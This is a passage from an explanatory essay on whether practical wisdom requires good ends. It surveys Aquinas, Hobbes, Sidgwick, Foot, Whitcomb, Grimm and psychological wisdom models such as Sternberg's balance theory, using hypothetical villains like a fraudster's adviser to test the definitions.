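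Aquinas also separates craftiness, which is thinking up a deception, from guile, which is carrying it out. The word "fraud" best fits guile carried out through deeds rather than words. So the adviser who designs the share scheme is crafty, and the client who acts on it commits fraud.

In 1651 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes used the word "prudence" differently. In *Of the Vertues Commonly Called Intellectual, and Their Contrary Defects*, the eighth chapter of *Leviathan*, he says that a man with a design in hand is prudent if he thinks over many things and notices ways they would serve it that most people would miss. This depends on experience and memory. Hobbes thinks that people of the same age have roughly equal amounts of experience, gained in different kinds of business. Governing a kingdom takes no more prudence than governing a family, just as a large picture takes no more art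 than a small one, and a farmer is more prudent about his own house than a Privy Counsellor is about someone else's.

Hobbes does not require that a prudent person's design be good. He does say that natural wit needs steady direction to "some approved end", but he goes on to criticize minds that wander from one digression to the next, not minds fixed on something wicked. He applies the moral test to the means. Prudence combined with unjust or dishonest means is craft, which he calls "Crooked Wisdome". He thinks that fear or want usually drives people to it, and that it is a sign of a small spirit, because a great-spirited person despises such help.

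Hobbes and Aquinas would both say that Ruth was crafty when she invented the bank's rule, but they would disagree about what craft is. Aquinas thinks it resembles prudence but is opposed to it, whereas Hobbes thinks it is prudence with something added, so a crafty person has all the prudence that an honest one has. They would also disagree about a man who hates his neighbour and drives him out using only lawful means, say by buying the land around his shop and outbidding him for every lease. This man fits Hobbes's definition of prudence, but Aquinas would say his prudence is false.

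Hobbes also had a word for the share scheme, the Latin *versutia*, or "shifting", which he says means getting out of a present difficulty by entering a greater one, as when a man robs one person to pay another. He derives it from a term for borrowing at interest in order to pay the interest already due. A fraudster who pays his early investors with the later investors' money does this, and Hobbes calls it a shorter-sighted kind of craft. This criticizes the fraudster's reasoning as well as his morals, but it applies only to schemes that must collapse, so a defender of the demanding sense cannot extend it to every fraud. Even in those schemes, the adviser may have planned for the collapse, since the client also asks the adviser when to stop.

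This rests on a view of the mind quite unlike Aristotle's. Hobbes says that thoughts serve desires as scouts and spies, finding the way to the things desired. He thinks differences in wit come from differences in passion, chiefly in how much people want power, and he counts riches, knowledge and honour as kinds of power. Someone with no great passion for any of these may be a good man, in that he gives no offence, but he can't have much judgement. Hobbes calls passion that is too strong madness. Aristotle held that vice spoils judgement, whereas Hobbes held that a fair amount of ambition makes it good. Both are claims about cause, and neither philosopher supports his with more than ordinary observation.

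### The swindler and the murderer

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick tested the neutral definition against the way people speak. He says the most obvious part of what "practical wisdom" means is a tendency to see the best means, in life generally, to whatever ends human motives lead us to seek. But he notices that this can't be the whole meaning, because nobody would call the most accomplished swindler wise, though we would readily call him clever and ingenious. We call a man who is good at achieving his ambitions "worldly-wise", not wise without qualification. So wisdom implies right judgement about ends as well as means.

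Sidgwick thought a reasonable person might adopt any of several ultimate ends, including their own happiness and everyone's happiness. He concluded that the ordinary word "wise" doesn't pick out one of them, because people assume that the wise man achieves them all at once, being perfectly moral and making both himself and mankind as happy as possible. So the word doesn't help when the ends conflict. Suppose Ruth is offered a job she has always wanted, but it is too far away for her to look after her uncle, and nobody else will. Is it wise to go or to stay? Sidgwick says that common sense "gives no clear reply".

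This weakens the idea that good ends are part of the word's meaning. If Sidgwick is right, the meaning excludes the swindler but doesn't settle how far a wise person's concern must extend. He also moves rather quickly from judging an end right to adopting it. He says that someone who recognizes only one rational end won't call a man wise who *adopts* another, but that man might judge correctly and still adopt the wrong end.

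Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who helped revive the study of the virtues, returned to Aristotle's contrast in her 1978 essay "Virtues and Vices". According to one reader's summary of *Virtues and Vices*, she draws it much as he did and connects wisdom only with good ends. *Phillipa Foot*, a teaching outline from the University of Idaho, adds that she thought wisdom involved the will as well as the intellect. A person might know the proper goals of life, and even how to reach them, but lack the will to pursue them. Foot would not call this person wise, though Aquinas would credit her with imperfect prudence. The outline also says that Foot, unlike Aristotle, believed anyone who wants to be wise can become so, in which case the adviser's unusual intelligence is no sign that he is wise.

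Foot thinks that wisdom always operates as a virtue, but that courage and prudence may not. *Philippa Foot and I Exchange Words*, a blog post by one of her critics, quotes her on a man who commits a murder for gain in the face of real danger. She says that he is certainly no coward, and suggests that he has courage but that "in him courage is not a virtue". Prudence can fail in a similar way, she thinks, since in some people it is only an anxious concern for safety. Her critic wants to treat courage exactly as Foot treats wisdom. He objects that a murderer has no courage at all, because courage means doing what is right in spite of fear.

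One could instead treat wisdom as Foot treats courage. The fraud's adviser would then be wise, though in him wisdom would not be a virtue. Nothing in the murderer example rules this out. Foot needs a reason to treat wisdom differently, and if the reason is only that "wisdom" means skill directed at good ends, she has only told us how she uses the word. *Philippa Foot a snapshot*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that she thought a practically rational person must recognize that whatever protects and sustains human life matters more than what is merely pleasant. A man who put fashion before the basic needs of life would be making a mistake, however steadily he wanted it. This gives "good ends" some content that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. Still, a selfish man can agree that food matters more than clothes and care only about feeding himself. To count against the adviser, Foot's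 principle has to cover the pensioners' lives as well as his client's.

### Where the boundaries fall

| | Skill that can serve a bad end | Word that includes a moral requirement | What the requirement concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | cleverness, keen sight | wisdom | guiding everything else towards happiness |
| Aristotle | cleverness | practical wisdom | seeing the best end, and acting on it |
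| Aquinas | cleverness, false prudence | prudence, with nothing added | the end of one's whole life, honest means, and action |
| Hobbes | prudence | none, though "craft" marks a fault | honest means |
| Sidgwick | cleverness, ingenuity | wisdom | judging ends rightly, without saying which |
| Foot | cleverness | wisdom | good ends, and the will to pursue them |

Most of these philosophers reserve one word for something a villain can't have, and all of them have a word for what he can have. This is decent evidence that the distinction is useful and that the demanding sense isn't a recent invention. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the demanding sense is the right one, because they largely took it from one another. Aristotle studied with Plato. Aquinas cites Aristotle as his authority in the article where he answers the question, and Vogler describes Aquinas's account as deeply indebted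 to Aristotle's. Foot quotes Aquinas in her discussion of the murderer. Hobbes, who stands furthest from this tradition, also disagrees most.

Some of the disagreement is verbal. Hobbes would say that a robber can be prudent, and Aquinas would say that he can't, except by way of resemblance. But Hobbes means by "prudent" roughly what Aquinas means by "clever", so they could agree that the robber plans well and that his methods are dishonest. They would still disagree about whether he is mistaken about what is worth having. Aquinas thinks he is, because he takes something that only seems good to be good. If thoughts are only scouts for our desires, as Hobbes says, it is hard to see what the robber could be mistaken about, so long as he really wants the money.

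Agreement among texts, however many, cannot settle whether practical wisdom requires good ends by definition. It also cannot settle whether vice dulls people's judgement or ambition sharpens it.

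## Thought experiments about the wise villain

In 1999 the philosopher Sharon Ryan proposed that a wise person must know how to live well and appreciate the true value of living well. She had earlier also required a wise person to be free and to live well because of what she knew. Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, thought Ryan was right to drop those extra requirements, since someone can choose sensibly all her life and have such bad luck that every choice ends in tragedy. But he thought she should have dropped appreciation too, and argued for this with two imagined characters, a sage who stops caring about the good life and a devil who works against it.

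### The sage and the devil

Whitcomb imagines a wise man who knows how to live well and wants to. The man catches an illness that would kill him, and the drug that cures it sends him into a deep depression. Now he wants only to sit alone in the dark. He still knows everything he knew before, and people who come to him for advice can get it with a little prodding. Whitcomb thinks that they should not feel cheated, and that the doctor need not have warned the man that the drug might cost him his wisdom. He says it would be unfair to add loss of wisdom to the man's troubles. Whitcomb concludes that a wise person need not want or value the good life.

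He makes a similar case against Aristotle, using a sage whom someone forces into heroin addiction. Addiction is a kind of weakness of will, which for Aristotle rules out wisdom, but Whitcomb thinks this man is still wise. (He allows that one could stop translating *phronesis* as "practical wisdom" instead of rejecting Aristotle's account.)

In the German legend, the scholar Faust sells his soul to the devil Mephistopheles, who knows which advice will make Faust's life go badly and gives it. Whitcomb infers that Mephistopheles also knows which advice would make Faust's life go well, and therefore knows how to live well. Whitcomb calls him "wise but evil". In the story, the devil was also once an angel, and Whitcomb takes him to have been wise then. His desires changed when he rebelled, but he lost no knowledge. Whitcomb argues that if a drug that changes only the sage's feelings leaves the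 sage wise, the fall should leave the devil wise too.

Whitcomb requires a wise person to know some set of ends that would be enough for a good life, as well as the means to reach them. Wisdom on his account is therefore more than cleverness, and the devil counts as wise only if he knows which ends are worth having.

The argument from unfairness is weak. In *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*, a reply to Ryan, Fileva and Tresan (2012) point out that wisdom already depends partly on luck because it depends on intelligence. A drug can destroy a person's memory through no fault of his own, and it might destroy his wisdom the same way.

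Ryan answers that a wise person with depression would try to get help for it. Grimm accepts this and adds that the sage does live by his knowledge when he gives advice, since he is helping other people to live well. If he knew he could help them and didn't bother, we would be less inclined to call him wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a similar reply, that someone who does not care at all may be very knowledgeable but isn't wise. It also quotes the *Bhagavad Gita*, which describes a sage as someone whose mind stays calm in misfortune.

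These replies are rather harsh on people with depression, some of whom cannot phone for help. A gentler reply is that the drug has suppressed the sage's good ends without replacing them, as sleep does, and he would care again if it wore off. Mephistopheles has bad ends, not suppressed good ones, so someone could consistently call the sage wise and Mephistopheles unwise.

Whitcomb's sage and angel both became wise while they still wanted good things. The philosopher Matt Stichter, whose work the Encyclopedia describes, treats virtue as a kind of skill and argues that nobody has an expert skill without being motivated by the ends of the practice. A chess master who despises chess today presumably loved it once. If knowing how to live is like this, a villain could be wise only if he had been a better person earlier. That would be a causal link between good ends and wisdom, and neither of Whitcomb's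 stories counts against it.

### What the devil knows

Grimm, like Whitcomb, thinks that wisdom is a matter of knowing how to live well. He gives an example for each of the three kinds of knowledge he requires:

- *What is good or important for well-being.* Someone loses his job, finds that he can manage, and sees that losing his friends or his health would have been much worse. He now ranks these things more accurately.
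- *Where one stands in relation to it.* Smith rightly believes that a loving marriage matters, and wrongly believes that he has one, when his selfishness has been wearing it away for years. Grimm calls him a clear case of a fool.
- *How to get it.* A man may know that peace of mind matters, and that he is a long way from it, but have no idea what to do about it. The Stoics had a method, which was to remind themselves that health and reputation can vanish, and so learn not to want what they couldn't control.

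Grimm does not say which things are important for well-being. He also distinguishes fully wise people, who have attained these goods and perhaps don't exist, from people who are on the way to full wisdom. His three conditions describe the second group, so Mephistopheles might be partway to full wisdom, unless he lacks one of the three kinds of knowledge.

Grimm rejects Whitcomb's inference about Faust because a person can know how to do something badly without knowing how to do it well. His examples are poker, raising children and writing philosophy papers. He is plainly right about poker, since anyone can lose by betting everything on every hand. But someone who gets all of a hundred true-or-false questions wrong must know the answers. Whether Faust should sign is a similar question, and a devil who always steers him to the worse of two choices knows which is better. The devil might still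 be unable to plan a good life for Faust from the beginning, just as someone can hear a wrong note without being able to compose. So Whitcomb has shown that Mephistopheles knows something about living well, but less than Whitcomb claims. Whitcomb could also drop the inference and stipulate that the devil has this knowledge, as he in effect does with the fallen angel.

Jason Baehr suggests that it seems natural to call the devil wise because he is extraordinarily cunning, and we tend to mistake cleverness for wisdom. Grimm partly agrees, but prefers to call the devil, like Machiavelli or Tywin Lannister in *Game of Thrones*, only "wise in the ways of men". On this view, the devil fails the first of the three conditions because he thinks it better to rule in Hell than to serve in Heaven.

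Grimm introduces this false belief with the words "we can suppose". Whitcomb supposes the opposite, so they are describing different devils, and each may be right about his own. Baehr's explanation also covers only one kind of devil, one who has nothing but cunning. We can instead imagine a devil who is a clumsy liar and whom nobody trusts, but who understands exactly what makes a human life worth living. Anyone still tempted to call him wise can't be mistaking cleverness for wisdom, because he has very little cleverness.

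Grimm remarks that a self-centred wise person sounds like an oxymoron. He infers that the wise person is concerned with the good of the community, and that "knowing how to live well" must then mean knowing what it takes for the community to flourish. But someone can know what is good for a community without being concerned for it. In *Wisdom*, Grimm also says that someone who knew only what was good for daffodils or snails would not be wise in general. That is a point about what a wise person must know, not what they must care about, since a gardener who knows everything about snails may use that knowledge to kill them.

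"Living well" is also ambiguous, since it can mean having a life that goes well for oneself or having a morally good one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheng-hung Tsai holds that wise people know that well-being depends on the overall success of their attitudes, know the best means to it, and succeed at living well. None of these conditions explicitly concerns anyone else's good, so a contented swindler might meet them all.

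The same ambiguity weakens an argument against Whitcomb in the Encyclopedia, that it is deeply irrational to know how to live well and refuse to try. Ruining one's own life on purpose would certainly be odd, but the fraud's adviser may be ruining only other people's lives, and it is much harder to show that this is irrational.

### Knowing and not caring

Grimm's suggestion that nobody really knows what is good without acting on it would rule out any villain who knows what is good but acts against it. Grimm illustrates it with a passage from *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), in which the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard describes a man who claims to understand completely how Christ lived, poor and despised. Yet the man takes great trouble to make himself secure, watches anxiously for any sign of disfavour, and thanks God that everyone respects him. Kierkegaard asks how he could have understood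 what he claims to understand.

Grimm distinguishes two senses of "know". In the weak sense, a person knows something if it is true and he is disposed to agree with it. In the strong sense, he must also be disposed to act on it. If wisdom requires strong knowledge, the man in Kierkegaard's story is not wise. Grimm is inclined to go further and say that weak knowledge isn't knowledge at all, because it lacks belief, as in Schwitzgebel's case of Juliet, the professor with the racist reactions. But this argument assumes that knowledge requires belief, an idea Schwitzgebel himself resists in "Knowing that P Without Believing that P", written with Blake Myers-Schulz.

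There is a better reason to doubt that Juliet's case applies to villains. When she expects a black student to say something less intelligent, she reveals how she takes the world to be. Now suppose that a fraudster's adviser knows the scheme will ruin several hundred pensioners, and knows how terrible this will be for them. He tells his client to be abroad when the payments stop, drafts a soothing letter for the investors most likely to panic, and doesn't let his own mother invest. He does this because he believes the scheme will do great harm. His belief guides his actions as a belief should, just as the same belief could guide someone trying to help the pensioners.

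We can conclude that the adviser doesn't really believe the harm is bad only if we assume that believing something is bad includes being moved to prevent it. Philosophers who study moral motivation disagree about this assumption. Some accept it, and suspect that a man who says "I ought to pay her back" without feeling the slightest inclination to do it is only repeating what other people call right. Others think he could mean it, just as he can see that a painting is very fine without wanting it on his wall. The example of the adviser cannot settle this dispute, because each side will describe him to fit its own view, either as saying words he doesn't mean or as knowing that the harm is bad without being moved to prevent it.

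Even if everyone who judges that something is wrong feels some reluctance to do it, the reluctance may be slight. The adviser could feel a pang and still go to work. Showing that he lacks knowledge of the good would require the much stronger claim that such knowledge always governs what a person does. If that were true, nobody could act against this knowledge through weakness of will, so neither the addicted sage nor the adviser would have it.

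A defender of the demanding sense can avoid this dispute by granting that the villain has the knowledge but denying that knowledge is enough for wisdom. Moser and McFall do this in *Philosophy and Cruciform Wisdom* when they explain what St Paul meant by "spiritual wisdom". Their example is someone who knows that he can't save himself by God's standard of perfect love, and who hates this because he wants to depend on nobody. His knowledge may be beyond reproach. But according to Paul the fact he hates is a good one, so he lacks spiritual wisdom, which requires welcoming what is good. Moser and McFall count even grudging or indifferent acceptance as a deficiency. Their account at least makes clear what it adds to knowledge, but someone who uses "wise" in the neutral sense will ask why welcoming what is good is part of wisdom rather than a separate virtue.

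Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) contains a similar idea. Grimm quotes her as saying that wisdom unifies a person's desires and values as well as her knowledge. (In his draft, the next sentence of the quotation contradicts itself by describing an immoral wise person both as unsurprising and as surprising, perhaps incoherent. Zagzebski was probably contrasting wisdom with mere knowledge.) If she is right, the adviser lacks wisdom because he understands what is valuable but doesn't value it. According to Whitcomb, she also thinks that practically wise people make good choices most of the time, a view he rejects because of the sage, the devil and the addict.

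Christian writers have also had to explain how wise people can go wrong. Andrew Pinsent's "Wisdom and Evil", summarized in Chopp's review *The Wisdom of the Christian Faith*, discusses Solomon, who went astray despite his unsurpassed wisdom, and Aristotle, whom Dante put in hell. Pinsent borrows Aquinas's distinction between wisdom as a virtue and wisdom as a gift. The gift unites a person with God, so that he shares God's attitude to divine things. Without it, someone with a great deal of the virtue can still fall into ruin. This doesn't imply that Aquinas would have called the fraud's adviser practically wise, since neither Solomon nor Aristotle is a clear example of a villain, and Pinsent is writing about wisdom concerning divine things, which is different from prudence.

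### Four versions of the fraud's adviser

The theories disagree about some of the ways the adviser can go wrong. Ryan's position here is the one she reached in 2012, as Fileva and Tresan describe it. She holds that a wise person must have well-justified beliefs about how to live and about many academic subjects, have few unjustified beliefs, and be deeply committed to learning and to living rationally, which she takes to include treating others morally. The table assumes that all four versions of the adviser are well educated, perceptive and good at planning.

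| What he lacks | What he thinks about the pensioners | Whitcomb: is he wise? | Grimm: is he wise? | Ryan: is he wise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | Their ruin doesn't matter, because money is what life is for | No | No | Only if he has very good reasons for thinking so |
| Care | Their ruin will be terrible, and he feels nothing about it | Yes | No | No |
| Self-control | He must stop doing this to them, as he has told himself every week for six years | Yes | No | Perhaps, if he is deeply committed to stopping |
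| Concern beyond his group | He would do anything for his family and his client, but strangers must look after themselves | Yes, if he knows that strangers matter too | No | Probably not |

The adviser with false beliefs is the easiest case, since Whitcomb and Grimm both deny that he is wise. The case is more interesting when his mistake isn't his fault. Fileva and Tresan imagine another man called Smith, who reads an apparently decisive argument that we should take organs from unwilling people, including our own children, whenever this would save more lives. The argument contains a fallacy that is extremely hard to notice, and everyone he has most reason to trust on moral questions accepts its conclusion. According to Fileva and Tresan, Ryan's theory implies that if Smith is wise, he will be ready to offer up his children, and they don't think this sounds wise.

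Ryan does not require wise people to have true beliefs, because so much of what people once took for knowledge has turned out to be false that this requirement would exclude almost everyone who died long ago, including Socrates and Aristotle. Fileva and Tresan reply that false beliefs about physics or geography need not count against a person's wisdom, whereas false moral beliefs may. If so, Aristotle's views on slavery may count against his.

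The adviser who lacks self-control has good ends, since he knows what is worth pursuing and cares about it. Fileva and Tresan discuss a colonel who thinks it would be immoral to obey an order to send his troops up a hill, but who expects prison for himself and disgrace for his family if he refuses. They argue that a wise person must be able to resolve such a conflict and bear the sacrifice, which takes strength of character as well as judgement. If so, a colonel who reaches the right answer and then sends his troops up the hill is not wise. Whitcomb would presumably say that he might be, as he says of the addicted sage. This disagreement is about courage and willpower, and hardly anyone would call the colonel a wise villain.

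The case of the loyal adviser reduces to one of the other cases when we ask why he ignores strangers. Either he falsely believes that they don't matter, or he knows that they do and doesn't care. Nearly everyone is somewhat partial, doing more for their own children than for other people's, and neither Whitcomb nor Grimm says how partial a wise person may be.

The remaining case is the adviser who knows what makes a life go well but doesn't care. He is hard to classify because nothing else is wrong with him. He foresees consequences, controls his impulses, and could give excellent advice to anyone he wanted to help. His judgement is at least as good as the town adviser's in every respect, so if we refuse to call him wise, our reason must be his ends alone.

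Fileva and Tresan would refuse to call the adviser wise. Like Aristotle, they think that nobody can misuse wisdom, because good use is "part of the very notion of wisdom". They suggest that this is probably because a wise person can determine what is best, all things considered, and do it. But if the adviser can determine what is best and chooses not to do it, this explanation rules him out only if "can do it" means "does it". They admit that these remarks don't amount to much of a theory, and they suspect that any informative definition of wisdom will be circular.

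The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that wisdom seems incompatible with a deeply evil personality if we think of it as one of the highest human virtues. Whitcomb thinks wisdom cannot be a virtue, because people reliably act on their virtues and his devil and his sage don't reliably act on their wisdom. This argument works only for someone who already agrees that the devil and the sage are wise, and his opponents reject those verdicts because they think wisdom is a virtue.

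A defender of the demanding sense could instead argue that the adviser's judgement must be worse than it looks. According to the Encyclopedia, Rosalind Hursthouse thinks that practically wise people can see when someone is hurt or frightened behind a smile. Perhaps only people who care about others notice such things. A con man also looks closely, but for what he can use. He notices that a widow is lonely and has savings, but he may miss that she has stopped playing the piano, which a friend would ask about. If indifference narrows attention like this, the adviser knows less about good and bad lives than Whitcomb describes, which would count against him even on the neutral view. But this is a claim about how attention works, which nobody can test by imagining a case.

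Whitcomb accepts that wise people are rarely wicked, and he believes that any theory of wisdom should at least be consistent with this. Apart from Mephistopheles and perhaps Machiavelli, he can't think of anyone in literature, film or his own life who is both. He thinks wise people are rarely wicked because people who know how to live well will probably do so, just as people who know how to walk well seldom walk badly on purpose. But people do sometimes walk badly on purpose, as a beggar does when he fakes a limp, and fraud brings in much more money than begging. His evidence is also thin, since it is limited to the characters and people he happens to remember. A wise villain would understand people well enough to seem kind, so most people who met him would remember him as kind.

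## Definitions in psychology: Sternberg's common good and its rivals

Psychologists who want to measure wisdom have to say what would earn a high score, so they can't leave the case of the fraud's adviser open. Sternberg decided against him. His balance theory, published in 1998, defines wisdom as the application of tacit knowledge, "mediated by values", towards a common good. Evidence-Based Wisdom's *The Balance Theory of Wisdom* (2015) quotes the whole definition, which has several parts:

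- *Tacit knowledge* is what a person needs to know in some area of life that nobody teaches directly and that people often can't put into words. An employee who knows how a company really works, and not only how its managers say it works, has tacit knowledge of it.
- *Interests* can be a person's own (intrapersonal), such as power, prestige or pleasure. They can involve other people (interpersonal), or something larger, such as an organisation, a country or the natural environment (extrapersonal).
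- *Time spans* are the short term and the long term. Only some versions of the definition mention them.
- *Responses to the environment* are adapting to it, shaping it, or selecting a new one. Someone with a bad boss can put up with him, try to change him or look for another job.

A wise person balances the interests and the responses, but need not give them equal weight. Sternberg explains on his web page *Balance Theory of Wisdom* that the weight of each depends on how far an option contributes to the common good.

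### Paul and his mother

Sternberg and Glück's book *Wisdom* applies the theory to a family problem. Paul is a 42-year-old teacher with three children. His 78-year-old mother lives alone, has serious health problems, and is afraid of having a heart attack and dying with nobody there. She wants to move in with Paul and won't consider assisted living. His wife is willing, but he is sure it would be very hard on the family.

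Sternberg and Glück think two solutions might be wise, though they don't claim that either is perfect. She could move in for a six-month trial, or Paul could find her a home nearby, plan for outside help in case she gets worse, and try that for six months.

Now imagine a second Paul, who wants his mother's house and is just as good at thinking things through.

| Part of the theory | Paul who wants what is best for everyone | Paul who wants the house |
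|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | His mother agrees to things more easily if she can change her mind later | The same |
| His own interests | His job, and some peace in the evenings | The house |
| Other people's interests | His mother's fear, his wife's patience, his children's need for attention | The same, because an unhappy wife or a suspicious mother could spoil the plan |
| Larger interests | The local groups that would miss his mother if she moved | The same, because people there might ask questions |
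| Long term | Her health will get worse while his children need him less | The same, and she might change her will |
| Response | Offer her a six-month trial in his home | Offer her a six-month trial in his home, and sell hers in the fourth month |
| End | An arrangement they can all live with | The house |

The second Paul knows everything the first one knows and has considered the same people, but he treats their interests as obstacles. He therefore fails to balance them in Sternberg's sense, which requires using the common good to decide how much his wife's patience should count against his mother's fear. Without the common good, Paul would need some other end to weigh these interests. The second Paul's end is getting the house, so he can weigh every option by how likely it is to get him the house.

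### From "values" to "positive ethical values"

The second Paul values property a good deal, so the 1998 phrase "mediated by values" doesn't exclude him; only the common good does. The summary of *Teaching for wisdom* (Sternberg, Reznitskaya and Jarvin, 2007) defines wisdom as the application of intelligence, creativity and knowledge towards a common good, without mentioning values. On his website, however, Sternberg writes "mediated by positive ethical values", and in an interview in Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Wisdom Profiles*, given after a talk in 2017, he says "through the infusion of positive ethical values". He and Glück put it more bluntly in their book: "One cannot be wise in the absence of positive ethical values."

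Sternberg and Glück's examples of positive ethical values are compassion for the unfortunate, fairness, honesty, integrity and sincerity, which they think almost any culture would share. They specify "positive" because people can have warped ethical values, as terrorists do when they think it right to harm others.

The longer phrase matters most when someone pursues a good end by bad means. Sternberg sets out his more recent theory in an exchange with Glück and Ferrari in the *Review of General Psychology* (Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari 2026). The theory has seven parts, named after branches of philosophy, and the part on ethics includes the principle that ends do not justify means. This principle, which Aquinas also held, would count against Ruth when she protects her uncle by inventing a rule at the bank.

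The new theory also requires wise people to act for the good of people in general, however unlike themselves, and to do what they judge wise. Sternberg's idea of good ends therefore includes both requirements, which many philosophers treat as optional.

### Why Sternberg includes the common good

Sternberg's main reason for including the common good in his definition of wisdom is that capable people do terrible things. He says that people can use practical intelligence for bad or selfish ends, whereas a wise person also seeks good outcomes for others. In *It's Not What You Know, but How You Use It* (2002), he points out that Radovan Karadzic, then wanted for war crimes in Bosnia, was a physician who had trained as a psychiatrist, and that many leading Nazis had doctorates. He concludes that education offers little protection against evil-doing, or even against foolishness.

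These examples show that intelligence and schooling don't make people good. They also give us a reason to want a word for what Karadzic lacked. But we already have "compassion", "justice" and "decency", and someone who uses "wise" in the neutral sense could say that he lacked all three and leave open how wise he was.

Sternberg's more recent examples are closer to the wise villain. In 2026 he described leaders, whom he calls "wiseguys", who may have had wise things to say on tests and in university classes but became autocrats or served their own interests once they had power. Perhaps they were never wise and only sounded it, or perhaps they could judge well but stopped wanting to use that judgement for anyone else. Under Sternberg's definition the first description is correct, but the leaders' behaviour would be the same under either.

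Sternberg's definition may be a decision about how to use the word "wisdom" rather than a discovery about wisdom. Scientists are entitled to make such decisions. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, though Pluto itself had not changed. People can still object that a new definition strays too far from the old meaning or groups together things with little in common.

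The second objection could be serious for Sternberg. If people who judge well usually seek a common good, his definition describes qualities that occur together, and it makes sense to study them together. If they don't, it combines two separate things. A researcher who gave the second Paul a low wisdom score could not tell from the score whether he had judged badly or wanted the wrong thing.

A definition can also settle questions that look as if they need evidence. Sternberg objects to questionnaires that ask people how wise they are. Wise people know how little they know, he argues, so someone who gives themselves a very high rating is, "by the definition of wisdom", not so wise. He may well be right that such people are usually unwise. But if humility is part of the definition, no study could find a wise person who boasts, just as none could find one who is indifferent to the common good.

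Sternberg also has an argument that looks more like a discovery. He finds that people he considers exceptionally wise, among them Socrates, Abraham Lincoln, Mohandas Gandhi, Nelson Mandela and Malala Yousafzai, all promoted a common good and sacrificed a great deal for it. He doubts that they had happy lives, since several suffered violent attacks and one spent many years in prison. So he rejects Whitcomb and Grimm's view that wisdom is mainly about living well, at least if living well means what people usually imagine.

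The conclusion depends heavily on who is on the list. Most of these people are famous for what they did for others, so it is no surprise that they have serving others in common. Michel Ferrari, the third participant in the 2026 exchange, mentions Einstein, whom many people consider wise because he discovered deep truths about nature. He also discusses Odysseus, who came home in disguise, tricked and killed all the men who were trying to marry his wife, and then killed the servants who had slept with them. Ferrari marvels at his craftiness but finds the killing of the servants unwise, and adds that many ancient Greeks would probably have disagreed. If a list of wise people started with Odysseus, their shared quality might be cunning or patience.

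### Who decides what the common good is

Sternberg admits that there is no agreed definition of the common good. He says that a large part of wisdom is finding one and persuading other people that it is suitable. Sternberg and Glück say this is hard because people confuse the good of everyone with the good of their own side, as the Crusaders did when they set out to convert people for their supposed benefit. They add that parents believe they know what is good for their teenage children, who often disagree.

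The Crusaders are a problem for the theory because many of them presumably believed they were serving a common good. If wisdom requires only that a person *aim* at the common good as they see it, a sincere Crusader with enough knowledge and foresight could be wise. If it requires that the person be right about what the common good is, then whoever judges the Crusader has to know that too. Sternberg and Glück seem to want the stricter requirement, because they say truly wise people seek a common good without the blinders of self-interest. But people who want nothing for themselves can still be wrong about what is good for others.

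Glück (2026) sees the same difficulty. She writes that "orientation toward some greater good" sounds rather vague, and that moral psychology doesn't help much in choosing between several possible greater goods. Political opponents may all sincerely want a better world yet disagree completely about what it would be like. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide which groups to protect, how much, and what to give up to do so.

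Sternberg's theory requires the town's adviser, whose flood wall sends water into the village downstream, to take the village's interests into account. But it doesn't specify how many flooded cellars there would be too many, so two people who accept the theory could give her opposite advice.

### Definitions that leave ends out

Some psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by saying less about values. Paul Baltes, who started the first large research programme on wisdom at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, treated wisdom as expert knowledge about how to conduct a life and make sense of it. Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021), in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, list the five criteria of this Berlin model:

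1. rich factual knowledge about life;
2. rich procedural knowledge, which means knowing how to deal with life's problems;
3. seeing a problem in the context of a whole lifespan;
4. recognizing that people have different values and priorities, and tolerating the differences;
5. recognizing and managing uncertainty.

None of these concerns what a person is trying to achieve. Glück remembers Baltes insisting, in a discussion in Berlin, that whether some values are better than others was a question for ethics, not psychology.

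The fourth criterion does have some moral content, but it excludes the wrong people. A zealot who despises everyone outside his church would score badly on it, while the fraud's adviser would score well. The adviser knows that one investor wants security for her grandchildren and another wants to feel shrewd, and he is tolerant of both.

The Berlin model is not entirely neutral, though. Its definition mentions a person's development "toward excellence", and Baltes also held that wisdom coordinates mind and virtue. But a researcher who used only the five criteria could give both advisers the same high score.

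Grossmann's wise reasoning framework focuses on how people think through particular problems, specifically whether they recognize the limits of their knowledge, notice competing interests, consider other viewpoints and accept uncertainty. Unlike Sternberg, researchers who use it can score people without first deciding what the common good is. The drawback is that the second Paul could score well, since he noticed every competing interest.

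Halpern (2001), in *Why Wisdom?*, prefers a definition between these and Sternberg's. Replying to his proposal that schools teach wisdom, she agrees that children can learn to think from several perspectives, but finds it more meaningful to think of wisdom as critical thinking "within a system of values". Like Sternberg's 1998 phrase "mediated by values", this doesn't specify which values, so a swindler's critical thinking could count as wisdom if he had a system of values. Sternberg (2026) insists that critical thinking is not wisdom, because someone can think critically without aiming at a long-term common good.

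### The common wisdom model

In 2019 a "Wisdom Task Force" of researchers met to look for a definition that most of them could accept. They also surveyed other experts. Grossmann, Weststrate, Ardelt and others published the result, the common wisdom model, in 2020. It defines wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving", and has two main components.

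The first component, perspectival metacognition, means thinking about one's own thinking by weighing several viewpoints, the context and the limits of one's knowledge. The second is moral aspirations, which the authors describe as aiming to balance one's own interests with other people's and as an orientation towards a shared humanity.

*A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (Lees and Young, 2020) discusses one of the model's examples. A man has to catch a train to deliver the rings for a friend's wedding, and he can only get a ticket by stealing one from a distracted passenger who looks rich. On the model's account, an unwise person would simply apply the rule that stealing is wrong, whereas a wiser one would also consider that failing to arrive might be disloyal to his friends. Lees and Young reply that this is just weighing two options, as people do when they choose between tasty and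 healthy food in a fast-food restaurant, and that it need not involve thinking about thinking.

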